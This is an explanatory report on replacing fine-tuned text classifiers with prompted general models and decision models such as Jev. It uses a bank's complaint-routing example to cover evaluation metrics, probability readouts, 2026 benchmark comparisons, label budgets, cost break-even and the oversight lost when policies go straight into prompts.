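# Replacing fine-tuned classifiers with prompted general models: deployment, evaluation and oversight

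## How a classifier can be adapted to a task without training it

A classifier assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. A spam filter does this with email, and a hospital may use one to mark scans as urgent or routine. For decades, an organisation that wanted its own classifier had to collect examples, have people label them, and train a model on them. It can now write the rule for assigning labels in plain language and give that rule and each input to a general model that another company has already trained. In autumn 2026, TypeSafe AI, OpenAI and Microsoft released products for this kind of work.

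A bank might receive thousands of customer messages a day and want to send the complaints to a specialist team and the rest to the ordinary queue. A missed complaint leaves a customer without a proper answer, while a false alarm wastes a specialist's time. Some messages are hard to label. A customer who writes that the bank charged her twice may be complaining, or she may just want a correction, and the bank has to decide how to treat such messages before any software can sort them.

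### The trained route

The bank first writes guidelines that define what counts as a complaint, including in borderline cases. People then use them to label several thousand old messages. Often two people label some of the same messages, since their disagreements tend to show where the guidelines are vague. The bank sets aside some of the labelled messages as a test set, which it uses only to measure errors.

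The bank fine-tunes a model on the rest of the labelled messages. Fine-tuning takes a model that has already learned a good deal about language from large amounts of text and trains it further on labelled examples of one task. The training software gives the model a message, compares its output with the human label, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that the right label scores a little higher next time. After many such steps, the weights encode the bank's idea of a complaint, to the extent that the labels reflect it. The model is trained on the labels and not on the guidelines, so if the labellers misread a paragraph of the guidelines, the model learns the misreading.

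For each new message, the trained classifier returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of how likely the message is to be a complaint. The bank picks a threshold above which the system acts by itself, checks the results on the test set, and releases the system. Later changes are expensive. If the bank wants to separate complaints about fees from complaints about staff, it will probably need new labels and another round of training. In *Jev in the Wild*, a study of how developers use one of the new models, Ling, Xue and Ye (2026) give this as one reason conventional classifiers are poorly suited to decisions that change often.

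### What the test set measures

Suppose the bank's test set has 10,000 messages, and the labellers marked 500 of them as complaints. The invented counts below group the messages by the probability the classifier gave each one.

| Stated probability of a complaint | Messages | Actual complaints |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.9 | 300 | 270 |
| about 0.6 | 300 | 130 |
| about 0.2 | 400 | 80 |
| below 0.01 | 9,000 | 20 |
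| All messages | 10,000 | 500 |

Prevalence is the share of all inputs that truly belong to a class, here 500 in 10,000, or 5%. With the threshold at 0.5, the classifier flags the 600 messages in the top two rows, and 400 of them are complaints. Its precision, the share of flagged items that are correct, is 400/600, or 67%. Its recall, the share of true cases that it flags, is 400/500, or 80%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 increases precision to 90% but reduces recall to 54%. Lowering it to 0.1 increases recall to 96% but reduces precision to 48%. The best setting depends on how much a missed complaint harms the bank compared with a wasted review.

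Accuracy is of little use here. At a threshold of 0.5 the classifier gets 97% of the messages right, but a program that never flagged anything would get 95%. Precision also depends on how common complaints are. If they made up only 1% of the mail, and the classifier still flagged the same share of complaints and of other messages, its precision would fall from 67% to about 28%, because it would flag far fewer real complaints and roughly the same number of false alarms.

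Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the frequency of being right, which each row of the table shows. Of the messages rated at about 0.9, 90% are complaints, but only 43% of those rated at about 0.6 are, so the classifier is overconfident in that lower range. A well-calibrated classifier is not necessarily useful. One that gave every message in this test set a probability of 0.05 would be perfectly calibrated but could not distinguish complaints from other messages.

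The 20 complaints in the row below 0.01 are the hardest errors to find. The bank knows about them only because people labelled 9,000 messages that the classifier would have sent to the ordinary queue.

### The prompted route

A prompted classifier starts from the same guidelines, but the model itself receives them. The bank turns them into a policy prompt, which states the rule with its definitions and examples and lists the permitted labels. For each incoming message, the bank's software sends the prompt and the message to a general model, which returns a label. The method is called zero-shot if the prompt contains only instructions, and few-shot if it also includes a few worked examples, such as five old messages with their correct labels.

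Prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model adapts its output to the input, an ability researchers call in-context learning, and the adaptation lasts for one request. If a bank wants to separate complaints about fees from complaints about staff, it can edit a few sentences in the prompt, and the new rule applies to the next message.

A bank that trains a classifier needs labelled messages, and it can hold some back as a test set with little extra work. If it only writes a prompt, it can have a working classifier by the afternoon, but it will have no measurement of the classifier's errors unless it labels messages for that purpose.

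In-context learning also works on tables. *Closing the Context Gap* (2026) describes foundation models for tables as taking labelled rows and new, unlabelled rows together and predicting the missing labels in a single forward pass, or one run through the network. The best-known family is TabPFN, whose first version learned from synthetic tables. Prior Labs (2026) introduced the newest version in *TabPFN-3.5* on 14 September 2026. It accepts up to a million rows and 6,000 columns, compared with 1,000 rows and 100 columns for the first version. The bank could give such a model last year's complaints, with the age of each account, the sum in dispute and a label for whether the bank paid compensation, and get predictions for this year's. It would still need labelled complaints, even though it would not have to train the model. These models depend heavily on how many labelled rows they receive,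 so they suit an organisation that already has records with known outcomes.

### Two ways to read the answer

The simplest way to get a label from a language model is to have it write one. The model writes "complaint", and the bank's software looks for that word. Parsing can fail when the model writes a sentence around the label or makes up a third category. Developers can prevent much of this by limiting the model to permitted outputs, a technique called constrained decoding. However, free text lets the model work through a difficult message before choosing a label, and add a justification for a human reviewer.

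The alternative is to skip the writing and read probabilities directly. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. To classify, the software looks only at the scores of the tokens that stand for the listed options and ignores the rest. If there are n options with scores z₁ to zₙ, the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

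pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

If "complaint" scores 4 and "other" scores 2, the message's probability of being a complaint is e^4 / (e^4 + e^2) = 54.6 / (54.6 + 7.4) = 0.88. Software can compare this probability with a threshold, as it would the output of a trained classifier.

Because only the listed options are counted, their probabilities always add up to one, even when none of them fits. For example, if a message only reports a stolen card, the model might give 0.44 to "complaint", 0.06 to "other", and the remaining half to words such as "fraud". After the restriction, the bank sees 0.88 and 0.12, and can't tell from these figures that half of the probability was on other words. Adding an option such as "neither" helps if the bank thinks of it beforehand.

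A model's label probabilities and its written answer usually point to the same label, but not always. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026), a September 2026 review of 28 papers, cites one experiment in which the two matched whenever the written answer was valid. It also cites earlier work on instruction-following models in which the first-token probabilities did not match the written answer. A bank that tests its classifier with one kind of readout and deploys it with the other has therefore tested a slightly different system from the one it uses.

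*What is Jev?* (Jevals, 2026) compares two models' answers to the same support ticket, from a customer whose payouts kept failing and who had contractors to pay by Friday. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote four short lines of text, starting with the team that should handle the ticket and a remark about what that team does. TypeSafe's model Jev returned 0.97 for the billing team, 0.89 that the customer needed a reply the same day, and 0.07 that he was asking for a refund. A person could use either answer, but software that has to sort thousands of tickets needs numbers like Jev's or a reliable way to extract them from text.

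### From GPT-3 to decision models

The probability readout is several years older than the products now sold with it. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) popularized scoring candidate labels by their likelihood, with no training for the task. Tang and Zheng list several related methods. One recasts classification as filling in a blank, so that the model compares how well "complaint" and "other" complete a sentence about the message. Search engines have used models that judge whether a passage answers a query by comparing the scores of "true" and "false". Small models that accept new labels at request time also predate the current products.

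A decision model is a general model that returns a probability for each option the caller lists, instead of writing text. The caller sends an input and one or more questions, each with its own instruction and options, and may describe what each option means. Under Tang and Zheng's definition, the model must also be able to answer several questions about the same input in one run, each without access to the other answers.

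TypeSafe AI, a San Francisco company, released Jev in early access on 15 September 2026. The company's *Introduction* lists three kinds of question. A Choice picks one option from a list, a Score rates the input on a rubric, and a Noul (the company's term) gives the probability that a statement is true. The bank could send one message with a Noul to check whether it is a complaint, a Choice to pick the department and a Score to rate its severity. For the support ticket above, the Score question had four levels, from calm to angry. Jev gave "frustrated" a probability of 0.66, and the probability-weighted average of the levels was 2.34 on a scale from 0 to 3.

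The company advises developers to keep each question narrow and to combine the answers in code. For the bank, that could mean asking separately whether the customer expresses dissatisfaction and whether she wants something put right, then writing a line of code that defines which combination of answers counts as a complaint. A reviewer can then see which question produced a wrong result. However, this also moves part of the rule out of the prompt and into the program, where the complaints team may never look.

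Competitors followed within weeks. OpenAI's Decisions API appeared in early October, and Willison (2026), in *Release*, found its design very similar to Jev's, with the same three types of question. OpenAI announced the API's general availability on 22 October in *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026). In the example from Microsoft's *Use the Azure OpenAI Decisions API* (2026), a customer writes that a shop charged her twice and should return the extra money, and the developer asks the API whether she wants a refund. Microsoft also released its own model, Microsoft-Decision-1, in October. Kim and Qardahji (2026), in *Microsoft-Decision-1 as a judge in Foundry Evaluations*, present it as a replacement for models that write a whole paragraph to answer questions that have short, fixed answers.

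In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, Almeida (2026), TypeSafe's founder, writes that Jev cannot hallucinate. This is true only in the narrow sense that Jev cannot return a label nobody listed, and it can still choose the wrong one. Tang and Zheng found no clear sign that the interface itself makes decisions more accurate. Five of the papers they reviewed included a comparison with label probabilities from an ordinary language model. In one of these, which used the same underlying model and training data for both versions, both reached an average accuracy of 0.761. Most of the other papers had no such comparison, and all 28 appeared within nine days of Jev's release, so whether the interface improves accuracy is still fairly open. For the bank, a decision model is mainly a convenient probability readout, which the bank could also build on an open language model.

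### Early use

Developers took up Jev quickly. Ling and colleagues searched GitHub and found 2,170 public projects that used it by 22 September, one week after its release. Of these, 1,865 were new and 305 were existing projects that had added it. Most projects (77%) used Jev to judge whether an input had some property, which is the bank's kind of question. Another use, scoring or ranking things, appeared in 52%, and 31% used Jev to choose the next action. Many projects did more than one. Choice questions were used in 81% of the projects, Noul questions in 72% and Score questions in 45%. The largest category by field, content and expert tasks, made up only 17.8% of the projects.

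These figures measure developers' interest better than they measure deployment, because a public project can be a short experiment and a company such as a bank would keep its code private. The figures are also partly a product of prompted classification, since an AI agent running on GPT-6 Luna Max decided which projects counted and what each one was for, and a second agent reviewed the main decisions.

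AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), a conference organiser's profile of TypeSafe, describes a commercial case. Jack & Jill, a recruitment marketplace, uses Jev to score about 6,000 candidates per job and passes the top 2,000 to a second model. In an offline test across 150 jobs, Jev's shortlists kept 94.6% of the candidates whom hiring managers later asked to meet. The vendor supplied this recall figure, which does not count suitable candidates dropped by earlier screening as misses, since the managers presumably never met them.

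### Training by the vendor

"Fine-tuning-free" means that the deploying organisation does not fine-tune the model. Someone has still trained it, often to be used in this way. TypeSafe, for example, uses a method it calls Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. According to AI Engineer, the method aims to make answers with a stated probability of 80% correct about 80% of the time. The company has not published the model's architecture, training data or exact reward.

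Smith (2026) reports in *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* that Microsoft made Microsoft-Decision-1 by further training Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. Weeks later, on 18 November, Microsoft (2026) released version 1.1, which replaced Qwen with Google's Gemma 4 as the pretrained model and again added specialised training for decisions.

Special training of this kind is not strictly necessary. One of the open systems in Tang and Zheng's review uses an unmodified 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and reads the probabilities of the option letters. In a comparison on social-science texts, it had the best typical score of the open decision systems. But the model still has some notion of what a complaint is from its general training, and that notion influences its answer when the bank's prompt doesn't settle a case.

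If the bank trains its own classifier, it can search its labelled messages for the ones that caused a mistake. With a prompted classifier, it can read the whole rule in the prompt, but the vendor holds the model's training data. If the system keeps filing polite complaints under other mail, the bank can reword the prompt and measure again, but it may never learn whether its wording or the model was at fault.

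## Choosing between a prompt and a trained model

The bank's choice depends on how accurate each kind of classifier is on the bank's messages, how many labels it has, how many messages arrive, how quickly it needs an answer, and how often its definition of a complaint changes. Comparisons from 2026 suggest that a trained classifier is usually better when an organisation has tens of thousands of labels, and a prompted one when it has very few. In between, the better choice varies widely by task.

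Most of these comparisons report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall: F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). On the bank's test set, precision was 67% and recall was 80%, so F1 was 0.73. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. One point on either score is 0.01.

### Accuracy with plenty of labels

*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared three encoders (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa) with two general models (GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5). An encoder is a fairly small language model that reads text but does not write it, and is the usual starting point for a trained text classifier. The study tested the general models both zero-shot and few-shot. The table gives the best macro-F1 for each kind of model, out of 100.

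| Benchmark | Labels for training | Best trained | Best prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews, 2 classes) | 25,000 | 94.8 | 96.5 |
| SST-2 (phrases from reviews, 2 classes) | 47,144 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| AG News (news topics, 4 classes) | 120,000 | 94.6 | 91.4 |
| DBPedia (types of entity, 14 classes) | 560,000 | 99.4 | 98.8 |

Claude had the best prompted score each time. The trained classifiers clearly outperformed the prompted models only on news topics, despite being trained on many labelled texts. Adding examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o's score on SST-2 from 87.0 to 90.5, but lowered Claude's on AG News and made every request longer and more expensive.

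*Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (Meher, 2026) found a larger gap. Models had to decide which of nine attack types applied to each report from the Global Terrorism Database, and a report counted as correct only if all nine yes-or-no labels were right. Three models were fine-tuned on 170,623 events from before 2017. On a sample of 2,000 later events, the weakest, ConflLlama, got 72.9% right, and the best, ConfliBERT, got 79.7%. Among the commercial APIs, Gemini 3 Flash got 65.9%, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 61.0% and DeepSeek V3.2 got 56.5%.

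Part of this gap is because the prompt listed the nine attack types but gave no examples. One type is "Unknown", which the database's coders use when a report does not fit elsewhere. The three APIs had F1 scores between 0.03 and 0.09 on that class, while the two fine-tuned encoders, which were trained on thousands of examples of it, scored above 0.6. A longer prompt might have explained when coders choose "Unknown", if their practice had been documented. On bombings, Gemini and one of the encoders both scored 0.95. Gemini's macro-F1 was slightly higher than that encoder's (0.602 against 0.580) because the encoder did poorly on rare types such as hijackings.

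Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, covered more tasks and newer models. They ran Jev and 19 language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, zero-shot on 7,977 items from 18 tasks, such as detecting stance, humour and persuasion. Three tasks served as a pilot, so the main results cover the other 15. Jev scored below the best language model on 14 of the 15, by a median of 11.6 macro-F1 points, and cost about 1/44 as much.

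That comparison slightly favors the language models, because the "best language model" is whichever one scored highest on each task's test items, and a researcher has to pick a model before seeing those items. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest median score, 66.9, compared with 58.1 for Jev. The cost ratio also depends on which model is compared with Jev. Gemma 4 31B, an open model, had a median score of 61.1 and cost about twice as much as Jev.

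Ziems and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa models for the same tasks in 2023. On 9 of the 17 tasks with a RoBERTa score, the fine-tuned model still beats every zero-shot model Ibrahim and Zaki ran. The differences are sometimes large, in both directions. On empathy in peer-support conversations, RoBERTa scored 71.6 and the best zero-shot model 31.4, while on stance RoBERTa scored 36.1 and the best zero-shot model 75.8.

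### The models of late 2026

Newer general models have narrowed the average gap with fine-tuned classifiers, but the gap still varies as widely from task to task. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) tested several systems on sorting social-media posts into joy, sadness, anger or fear, using ten datasets in five languages. Jev, OpenAI's Decisions API and GPT-6 Luna all averaged about 71 points without training, while an encoder fine-tuned on the training part of each dataset averaged 71.7. The test sets were too small to rule out a true gap of four or five points.

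An average like this is not much help to someone with a single task. The three prompted systems beat the encoders by 13 to 16 points on German Reddit posts but lost by 17 to 22 on GoEmotions, a large set of English Reddit posts. Piccolo and colleagues estimate that the difference between Jev and the encoder on a dataset outside the study could plausibly range from 22 points in the encoder's favour to 20 in Jev's.

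They also tested the two encoders on datasets other than the one that supplied their training labels. The encoders' scores fell by 16.3 and 9.5 points, and the three prompted systems then beat them by 8 to 15 points. A bank would face this problem if it bought a classifier trained on another company's mail, or trained one on its own emails and used it on chat messages.

In *NEPSEE* (2026), a benchmark for the sentiment of Nepali sentences, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1.9 points above NepBERTa, a fine-tuned encoder. The difference may be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −1.5 to 5.1. Still, a general model that can match an encoder built for Nepali is useful where labelled text is scarce.

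Prompting did much better than training in a study with few labels. *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots* (Weisser and Lukassen, 2026) tested whether models could spot customers who intend to leave a company. GPT-6.2 Sol had an F1 of 0.94 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had 0.90, while the six best of 16 decision models scored between 0.93 and 0.95. Two simple classifiers, each trained on about 250 labelled rows, scored 0.62 and 0.65.

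The simple trained classifiers had particular trouble when the label depended on who was asking. For example, "I want to switch from Swisscom to Salt" is bad news for Swisscom and good news for Salt. On 81 rows of this kind, the classifiers were right 51% and 60% of the time, while the six leading decision models were right 98% or 99% of the time. The three weakest decision models had F1 scores between 0.73 and 0.81 on the full data, so a buyer cannot assume that a model is accurate because it is a decision model.

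This is a weak test of trained models, since neither classifier was a fine-tuned encoder. The messages have also been public since 2018, so some of the general models may have been trained on them. Weisser and Lukassen cite another 2026 study that tested a stronger trained model, a telecom provider's own fine-tuned classifier. On call transcripts, it had an F1 of 0.91, compared with 0.95 for zero-shot GPT-4, but the test set contained only 28 customers who wanted to leave.

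Payment data are a clear exception. *VRLLM* (Dou, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Visa, tested whether models could find a rare class of transaction from hundreds of fields per record. At the false positive rate Visa accepts, frontier language models without training on its data had a recall of 0.00% on a sample of 10,000 transactions. Visa's production model had 37.5% on a larger test set, and a small language model fine-tuned for the study on billions of records had 38.3%. The relevant patterns are presumably spread over so many past transactions that nobody could write them into a prompt. TabPFN-3 and three similar models for tables also did poorly, finding between 3.2% and 6.1% of the positives even with 800,000 labelled transactions in the context of each request.

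### How many labels it takes

An organisation without labels needs to know how many it would have to collect before a trained model becomes more accurate than a prompted one. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) measured this in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, an encoder, on random subsets of 100, 250, 500, 1,000, 2,500 and, where available, 5,000 labels, five times at each size, and then on all the labels. They did the same at three training-set sizes with Qwen3.5-4B, a small general model, using QLoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves memory by training a few added weights on top of a compressed copy of the model.

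The table shows how many labels each model needed to overtake Jev. Iqbal and colleagues counted a model as ahead only when the whole 95% interval for its lead was above zero. They tested only certain training-set sizes, so most entries are ranges.

| Dataset | Classes | Jev's macro-F1 | DeBERTa's with all labels | Labels DeBERTa needed | Labels Qwen needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 3 | 51.4 | 70.3 | 100–250 | 100 or fewer |
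| FPB (financial sentiment) | 3 | 75.2 | 87.0 | 250–500 | 100 or fewer |
| TREC-6 (type of question) | 6 | 92.2 | 97.1 | 1,000–2,500 | 500–2,500 |
| HWU64 (requests to a home assistant) | 64 | 90.8 | 93.9 | 2,500–5,000 | 500–2,500 |
| CLINC150 (requests to an assistant) | 150 | 97.8 | 98.0 | not reached with 14,939 | 500–2,500, barely |

The spread probably has several causes. Jev is already right nearly every time on CLINC150, so a trained model has little room to improve on it there, whereas on hate speech it has a lot. Labels are also much more useful when there are fewer classes, since 2,500 of them give an average of 833 examples per class on the three-class tasks but only 17 on CLINC150.

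The starting model matters too. An encoder has to learn what each class means from labelled examples, and with 100 examples, 50 of the 150 classes in CLINC150 had none. With that training set, DeBERTa, an encoder, was 76 points behind Jev. Qwen, whose prompt included the class names, was less than 3 points behind.

A few hundred labels may also be enough to correct a model that applies a class more broadly than the labellers do. On hate speech, for example, labellers put 30.9% of the texts in the hate-speech class, but Jev and two other decision models gave that class an average probability of between 44% and 58%. A better definition in the prompt might correct this too, but the experiment did not test that.

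Iqbal and colleagues caution that the five datasets differ in subject and text length as well as in number of classes, so the table can't separate the effects of these differences. For the two datasets with many classes, they offered each model only the 18 to 22 labels in the correct group, which is easier than choosing among all 64 or 150. In practice, some other component has to pick the group first, and a simple one they tried picked the wrong group for 6% to 7% of the texts. They tested no frontier language models, which might be harder to overtake than Jev.

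The trained models also used a separate set of between 498 and 2,994 labelled texts, not counted in the label budget, to choose training settings. When Iqbal and colleagues drew those labels from the budget instead, DeBERTa's ranges stayed the same, but Qwen only matched Jev on CLINC150.

The hate-speech and sentiment rows are probably the closest guide for the bank, which has two classes and a rule that leaves many borderline cases. But only 5% of its messages are complaints, so labeling 1,000 at random would yield about 50 complaints, and it would need to label 5,000 to get 250. Results with a few hundred labels also vary. The churn classifiers did badly with about 250, but Weisser and Lukassen cite a study in which a simple classifier with 189 training examples beat every zero-shot language model.

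### Speed

Latency, the time between sending an input and getting the answer, matters when a person or another system is waiting for that answer. The bank can take a second to route a complaint, but it may have less than that to check a card payment.

In the churn study, the leading decision models had median latencies of 260 to 600 milliseconds, compared with 950 to 1,510 milliseconds for the closed language models. The simple trained classifiers took 0.8 and 9 milliseconds on a laptop. Much of a decision model's speed advantage over an ordinary language model seems to come from how the vendor serves it. Piccolo and colleagues measured a median of 229 milliseconds for OpenAI's Decisions API and 1,107 milliseconds for GPT-6 Luna, the model the API runs on.

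A trained classifier can be slower than a prompted general model. Valdes Gonzalez ran the encoders on rented servers with two virtual processors each. On the long IMDB reviews, RoBERTa took a median of 622 milliseconds, while GPT-4o took 345, including network time. An organisation that needs answers in a few milliseconds will have to run a small model on its own hardware, near the system that uses the answers.

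### The break-even volume

A trained classifier costs money before it labels anything, and a prompted one costs money with every item. Let F be the fixed cost of labels and training, p the price per item of the prompted classifier, and t the running cost per item of the trained one. After N items, the trained route has cost F + tN and the prompted route pN. These are equal when

N = F / (p − t)

Suppose labels and training cost the bank $1,500, classifying each message with Jev takes 2,000 input tokens, and the trained classifier runs for free. Tang and Zheng report Jev's published price as $0.042 per million input tokens, with no charge for output. Each message then costs $0.000084, and the break-even volume is 1,500 / 0.000084, or about 18 million messages. At 5,000 messages a day, the bank would need almost ten years to reach that volume.

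At a hundred times that price, $4.20 per million tokens, the bank would break even after about 180,000 messages, or 36 days. Such a price is plausible, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost $3 per million input tokens in January 2026, and more for output.

Running a trained classifier also costs money. Valdes Gonzalez put the cost of the encoders at $5 to $33 per million requests, compared with $192 to $2,702 for the two prompted models. If the bank's classifier cost $33 per million, the saving over Jev would shrink from $84 to $51 per million messages, and break-even would move to about 29 million messages.

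With shorter inputs the saving can disappear. The zero-shot prompts for IMDB averaged 333 tokens with GPT-4o, which would cost about $14 per million requests at Jev's price. On that benchmark, DistilBERT cost $12 and RoBERTa $33. At these prices, a bank that chose RoBERTa would not break even at any message volume. It could lower the cost by running the model on its own machines. Meher classified 37,709 events on a consumer MacBook in five and a half minutes.

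F depends mostly on the cost of the labels. Meher paid between $5 and $15 for computing time to fine-tune a model and concluded that this was cheaper than running the full database through the commercial APIs once. That comparison holds for a researcher whose database already comes with labels, but the bank would have to pay people to read and label its messages.

The bank also pays F again when the rule changes. If it redefines complaints every quarter and has to relabel everything, it gets about 456,000 messages between changes. That is enough to recover $1,500 at $4.20 per million tokens, but far too few at Jev's price. This is the worst case for training, because some changes need only a few new labels. Fast-changing rules favour a prompt, but the bank still has to relabel its test set under the new rule to find out whether the edited prompt works.

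The formula leaves out the cost of that test set, which cancels because both routes need one. It can still be the largest expense. At 50 cents per label, the 10,000-message test set from the earlier example costs $5,000, over three times the total fixed cost in this calculation.

The two options also differ in other costs. Someone has to host and update a trained classifier. A prompt needs development too, and Meher estimates that a project's total API bill is 5 to 20 times the cost of one pass over the data, because researchers rerun the same texts while revising the prompt. API prices also change, and those for the models Meher tested changed by a factor of 1.5 to 3 over the preceding year. If the bank is not allowed to send customer messages to an outside company, it has to run an open model itself, and p becomes the cost of its own hardware.

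The formula's most important omission is probably the cost of mistakes. It treats both classifiers as equally accurate. One extra error per hundred messages means 10,000 more errors per million. If each error costs the bank one cent, that adds $100, which is more than Jev charges to label the whole million.

### Combining the two

The bank can also use a prompted model to label the training data for a small classifier. It would write a policy prompt, have a strong general model label 10,000 old messages, fine-tune an encoder on those labels, and then run only the encoder. At $4.20 per million tokens and 2,000 tokens per message, the labels cost $84. Computing time costs at most another $15, so F falls from $1,500 to about $100. Break-even drops to 1.2 million messages against Jev and to 12,000 against the more expensive model. When the rule changes, the bank edits the prompt, labels the old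 messages again and retrains the encoder.

Strands Decider 2B, one of the systems that Piccolo and colleagues tested, shows that a small model can gain from a larger one's answers. Its developers trained it partly to reproduce the outputs of Qwen3.5-4B. It scored 66.9 on the emotion datasets, compared with 57.1 for an ordinary language model of the same size and origin, but was still about 4 points behind Jev. Its median response time was 65 milliseconds. Its developers trained it for decisions in general rather than for one task, so the bank's results could be better or worse.

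The encoder would also learn the general model's mistakes, and a test set labeled by the same model would not reveal them. The bank therefore still needs people to label the test set.

Alternatively, the bank can run both, with the cheaper trained classifier answering when its confidence is high and passing other messages to the prompted model. Weisser and Lukassen cite a 2024 study by Arora and colleagues of requests to customer-service chatbots. The best language models scored about 8 F1 points higher than a small trained classifier, but the classifier was about 56 times faster. Sending only the classifier's uncertain cases to a language model came within about 2% of the language model's accuracy at half the latency.

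Ibrahim and Zaki tried this with Jev as the cheap first stage, keeping its answer when its confidence was at least 0.8 and passing the remaining cases to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Median accuracy was 67.4% at 56% of the cost of using Gemini alone, which scored 67.8%. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the second stage, the pair cost 27% as much as Haiku alone and was slightly more accurate (63.9% against 62.2%), because the two models tended to make different mistakes.

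These savings depend on the first model having low confidence when it is wrong. On the empathy task, Jev gave 78% of the items a confidence of at least 0.9. A cascade would have kept all of those answers, but only 38% of them were correct.

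## Writing the rule, and where its errors now surface

A bank that chooses a prompted classifier no longer needs people to apply its guidelines to thousands of messages before release. This saves money, but it also removes the stage where people used to find mistakes in the guidelines, often by accident.

In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) give the new arrangement that name because the written policy goes straight into the model's prompt, with no labelled dataset in between. They work at Spotify and write about content moderation, which means deciding which posts break a platform's rules. Much of the research on writing such prompts comes from content moderation or from social science, where researchers call their labelling guidelines a codebook.

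### What labelling did besides supplying examples

Annotators, the people who label messages, have to apply the rule to real cases, so they find out where it is vague. According to Palla and colleagues, they also made up scenarios to test a policy and told its writers what was unclear. If two annotators gave the same message different labels, someone could settle the question before training began.

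*Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes such a process. The researchers used about 50 pilot texts to find ambiguities and missing rules, revised the guidelines, and then had five people label each text. On average, all five chose different labels for about 1% of the texts. This measure is lenient, because two matching labels keep a text out of the 1%, but it suggests that the pilot had removed the worst confusion.

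A large number of labels also limits the damage from any single mistake, which Palla and colleagues call statistical smoothing. Suppose annotators mislabel 5% of clear complaints. In a training set with several hundred of these messages, about 95% still have the right label, so the model will mostly learn to classify them correctly. If three people label each message and the majority decides, the error rate falls to about 0.7% (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³). This works only if the annotators make their mistakes independently, so a majority vote does not correct a misreading they share.

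Training a classifier produced a test set with little extra work, and a poor score on it also gave someone a reason to stop the release. When a team writes a prompt instead, nothing in the process requires them to measure errors before release.

Training a classifier was less careful than this may sound. Palla and colleagues point out that annotators' disagreements often stayed in the dataset, and that relabelling old examples after a policy change was often impractical. A bank could therefore train a model on examples labelled under two versions of its rule. Still, a person had a chance to catch many of the errors before they reached a customer.

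### Where each kind of error comes to light

The table compares the two routes for five common errors. It assumes the bank trains with reasonable care and releases its prompt without testing.

| Error | Where the trained route usually catches it | Where it appears in the prompted route | What happens to the old check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague term | Labelling, when two people read the rule differently | Live decisions, where the model picks one reading | Becomes optional |
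| Missing input | Labelling, when a person can't decide from the text and asks | Live decisions, where the model returns a label anyway | Becomes optional |
| Rare case | Labelling, when someone comes across it among thousands of messages | A customer's objection or a later audit | Vanishes |
| Wrong label | Training, where many correct labels outweigh it | Any live decision that a wrong example in the prompt affects | Vanishes |
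| Changed rule | Retraining, which comes with new labels and a new test score | Live decisions, from the first message after the edit | Becomes optional |

The optional checks take little work. The bank can still ask two people to label a small sample, and it can repeat this after every edit. The other two depend on having thousands of labels. If one of the five examples in a prompt is wrong, the examples have a 20% error rate, and there are too few correct ones to outweigh the mistake.

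A small sample also can't replace the wide reading that used to turn up rare cases. Suppose one message in a thousand comes from a relative handling a dead customer's account, and the guidelines don't mention such people. Someone labelling 5,000 random messages has a 99% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.999^5000), but with 50 messages the chance is 5%. Fifty messages will usually reveal common problems. If a vague phrase affects one message in ten, the chance of seeing at least one affected message is about 99.5%.

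Vague terms are easy to miss when only one model is prompted, because it gives a single answer. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, show that comparing several models can still reveal the disagreement. They had 13 language models and three human coders label 100 texts from each of 14 political-science studies, using the same codebooks. The models disagreed mostly about the texts that also divided the coders. In the more reliable half of the studies, the models' average disagreement was 0.075 for texts on which the coders were unanimous and 0.250 for the others, on a scale from 0 (all models agree) to 0.5 (they split evenly).

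*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) cites a similar figure from research on written principles for AI systems, in which different systems or people applying the same principles agreed only 73% of the time. A bank that changes its model may therefore change how its complaints rule is applied, even if the wording stays the same.

In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) think the loss goes beyond error checking. Human moderators discuss hard cases with each other, and in self-governing communities those discussions help the rules evolve. If a model takes over the work, the volunteers lose the practice that made them good at writing rules. Neumann and colleagues also note that a policy prompt sits in a "prompt stack", a hierarchy in which the model developer's instructions take priority over those of the organisation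 using the model. A rule that looks firm is therefore one instruction among several, and the organisation may not be able to read the others.

They conclude, in a position paper with no experiments, that these models should only assist human decisions, since a model cannot take responsibility for an outcome. That seems too broad for a task like the bank's, where a misrouted message usually causes a delay that staff can put right. Their narrower point, that a prompt needs testing and people need a way to contest the resulting decisions, also applies to the bank.

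### A procedure for writing the prompt

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written with the safety-tools organisation ROOST, divides a policy prompt into four parts: an instruction on what to do and how to answer, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and does not fall under the rule, and four to six short examples close to the boundary. The guide is for a model that OpenAI trained to apply written policies, but little of its advice on writing is specific to that model.

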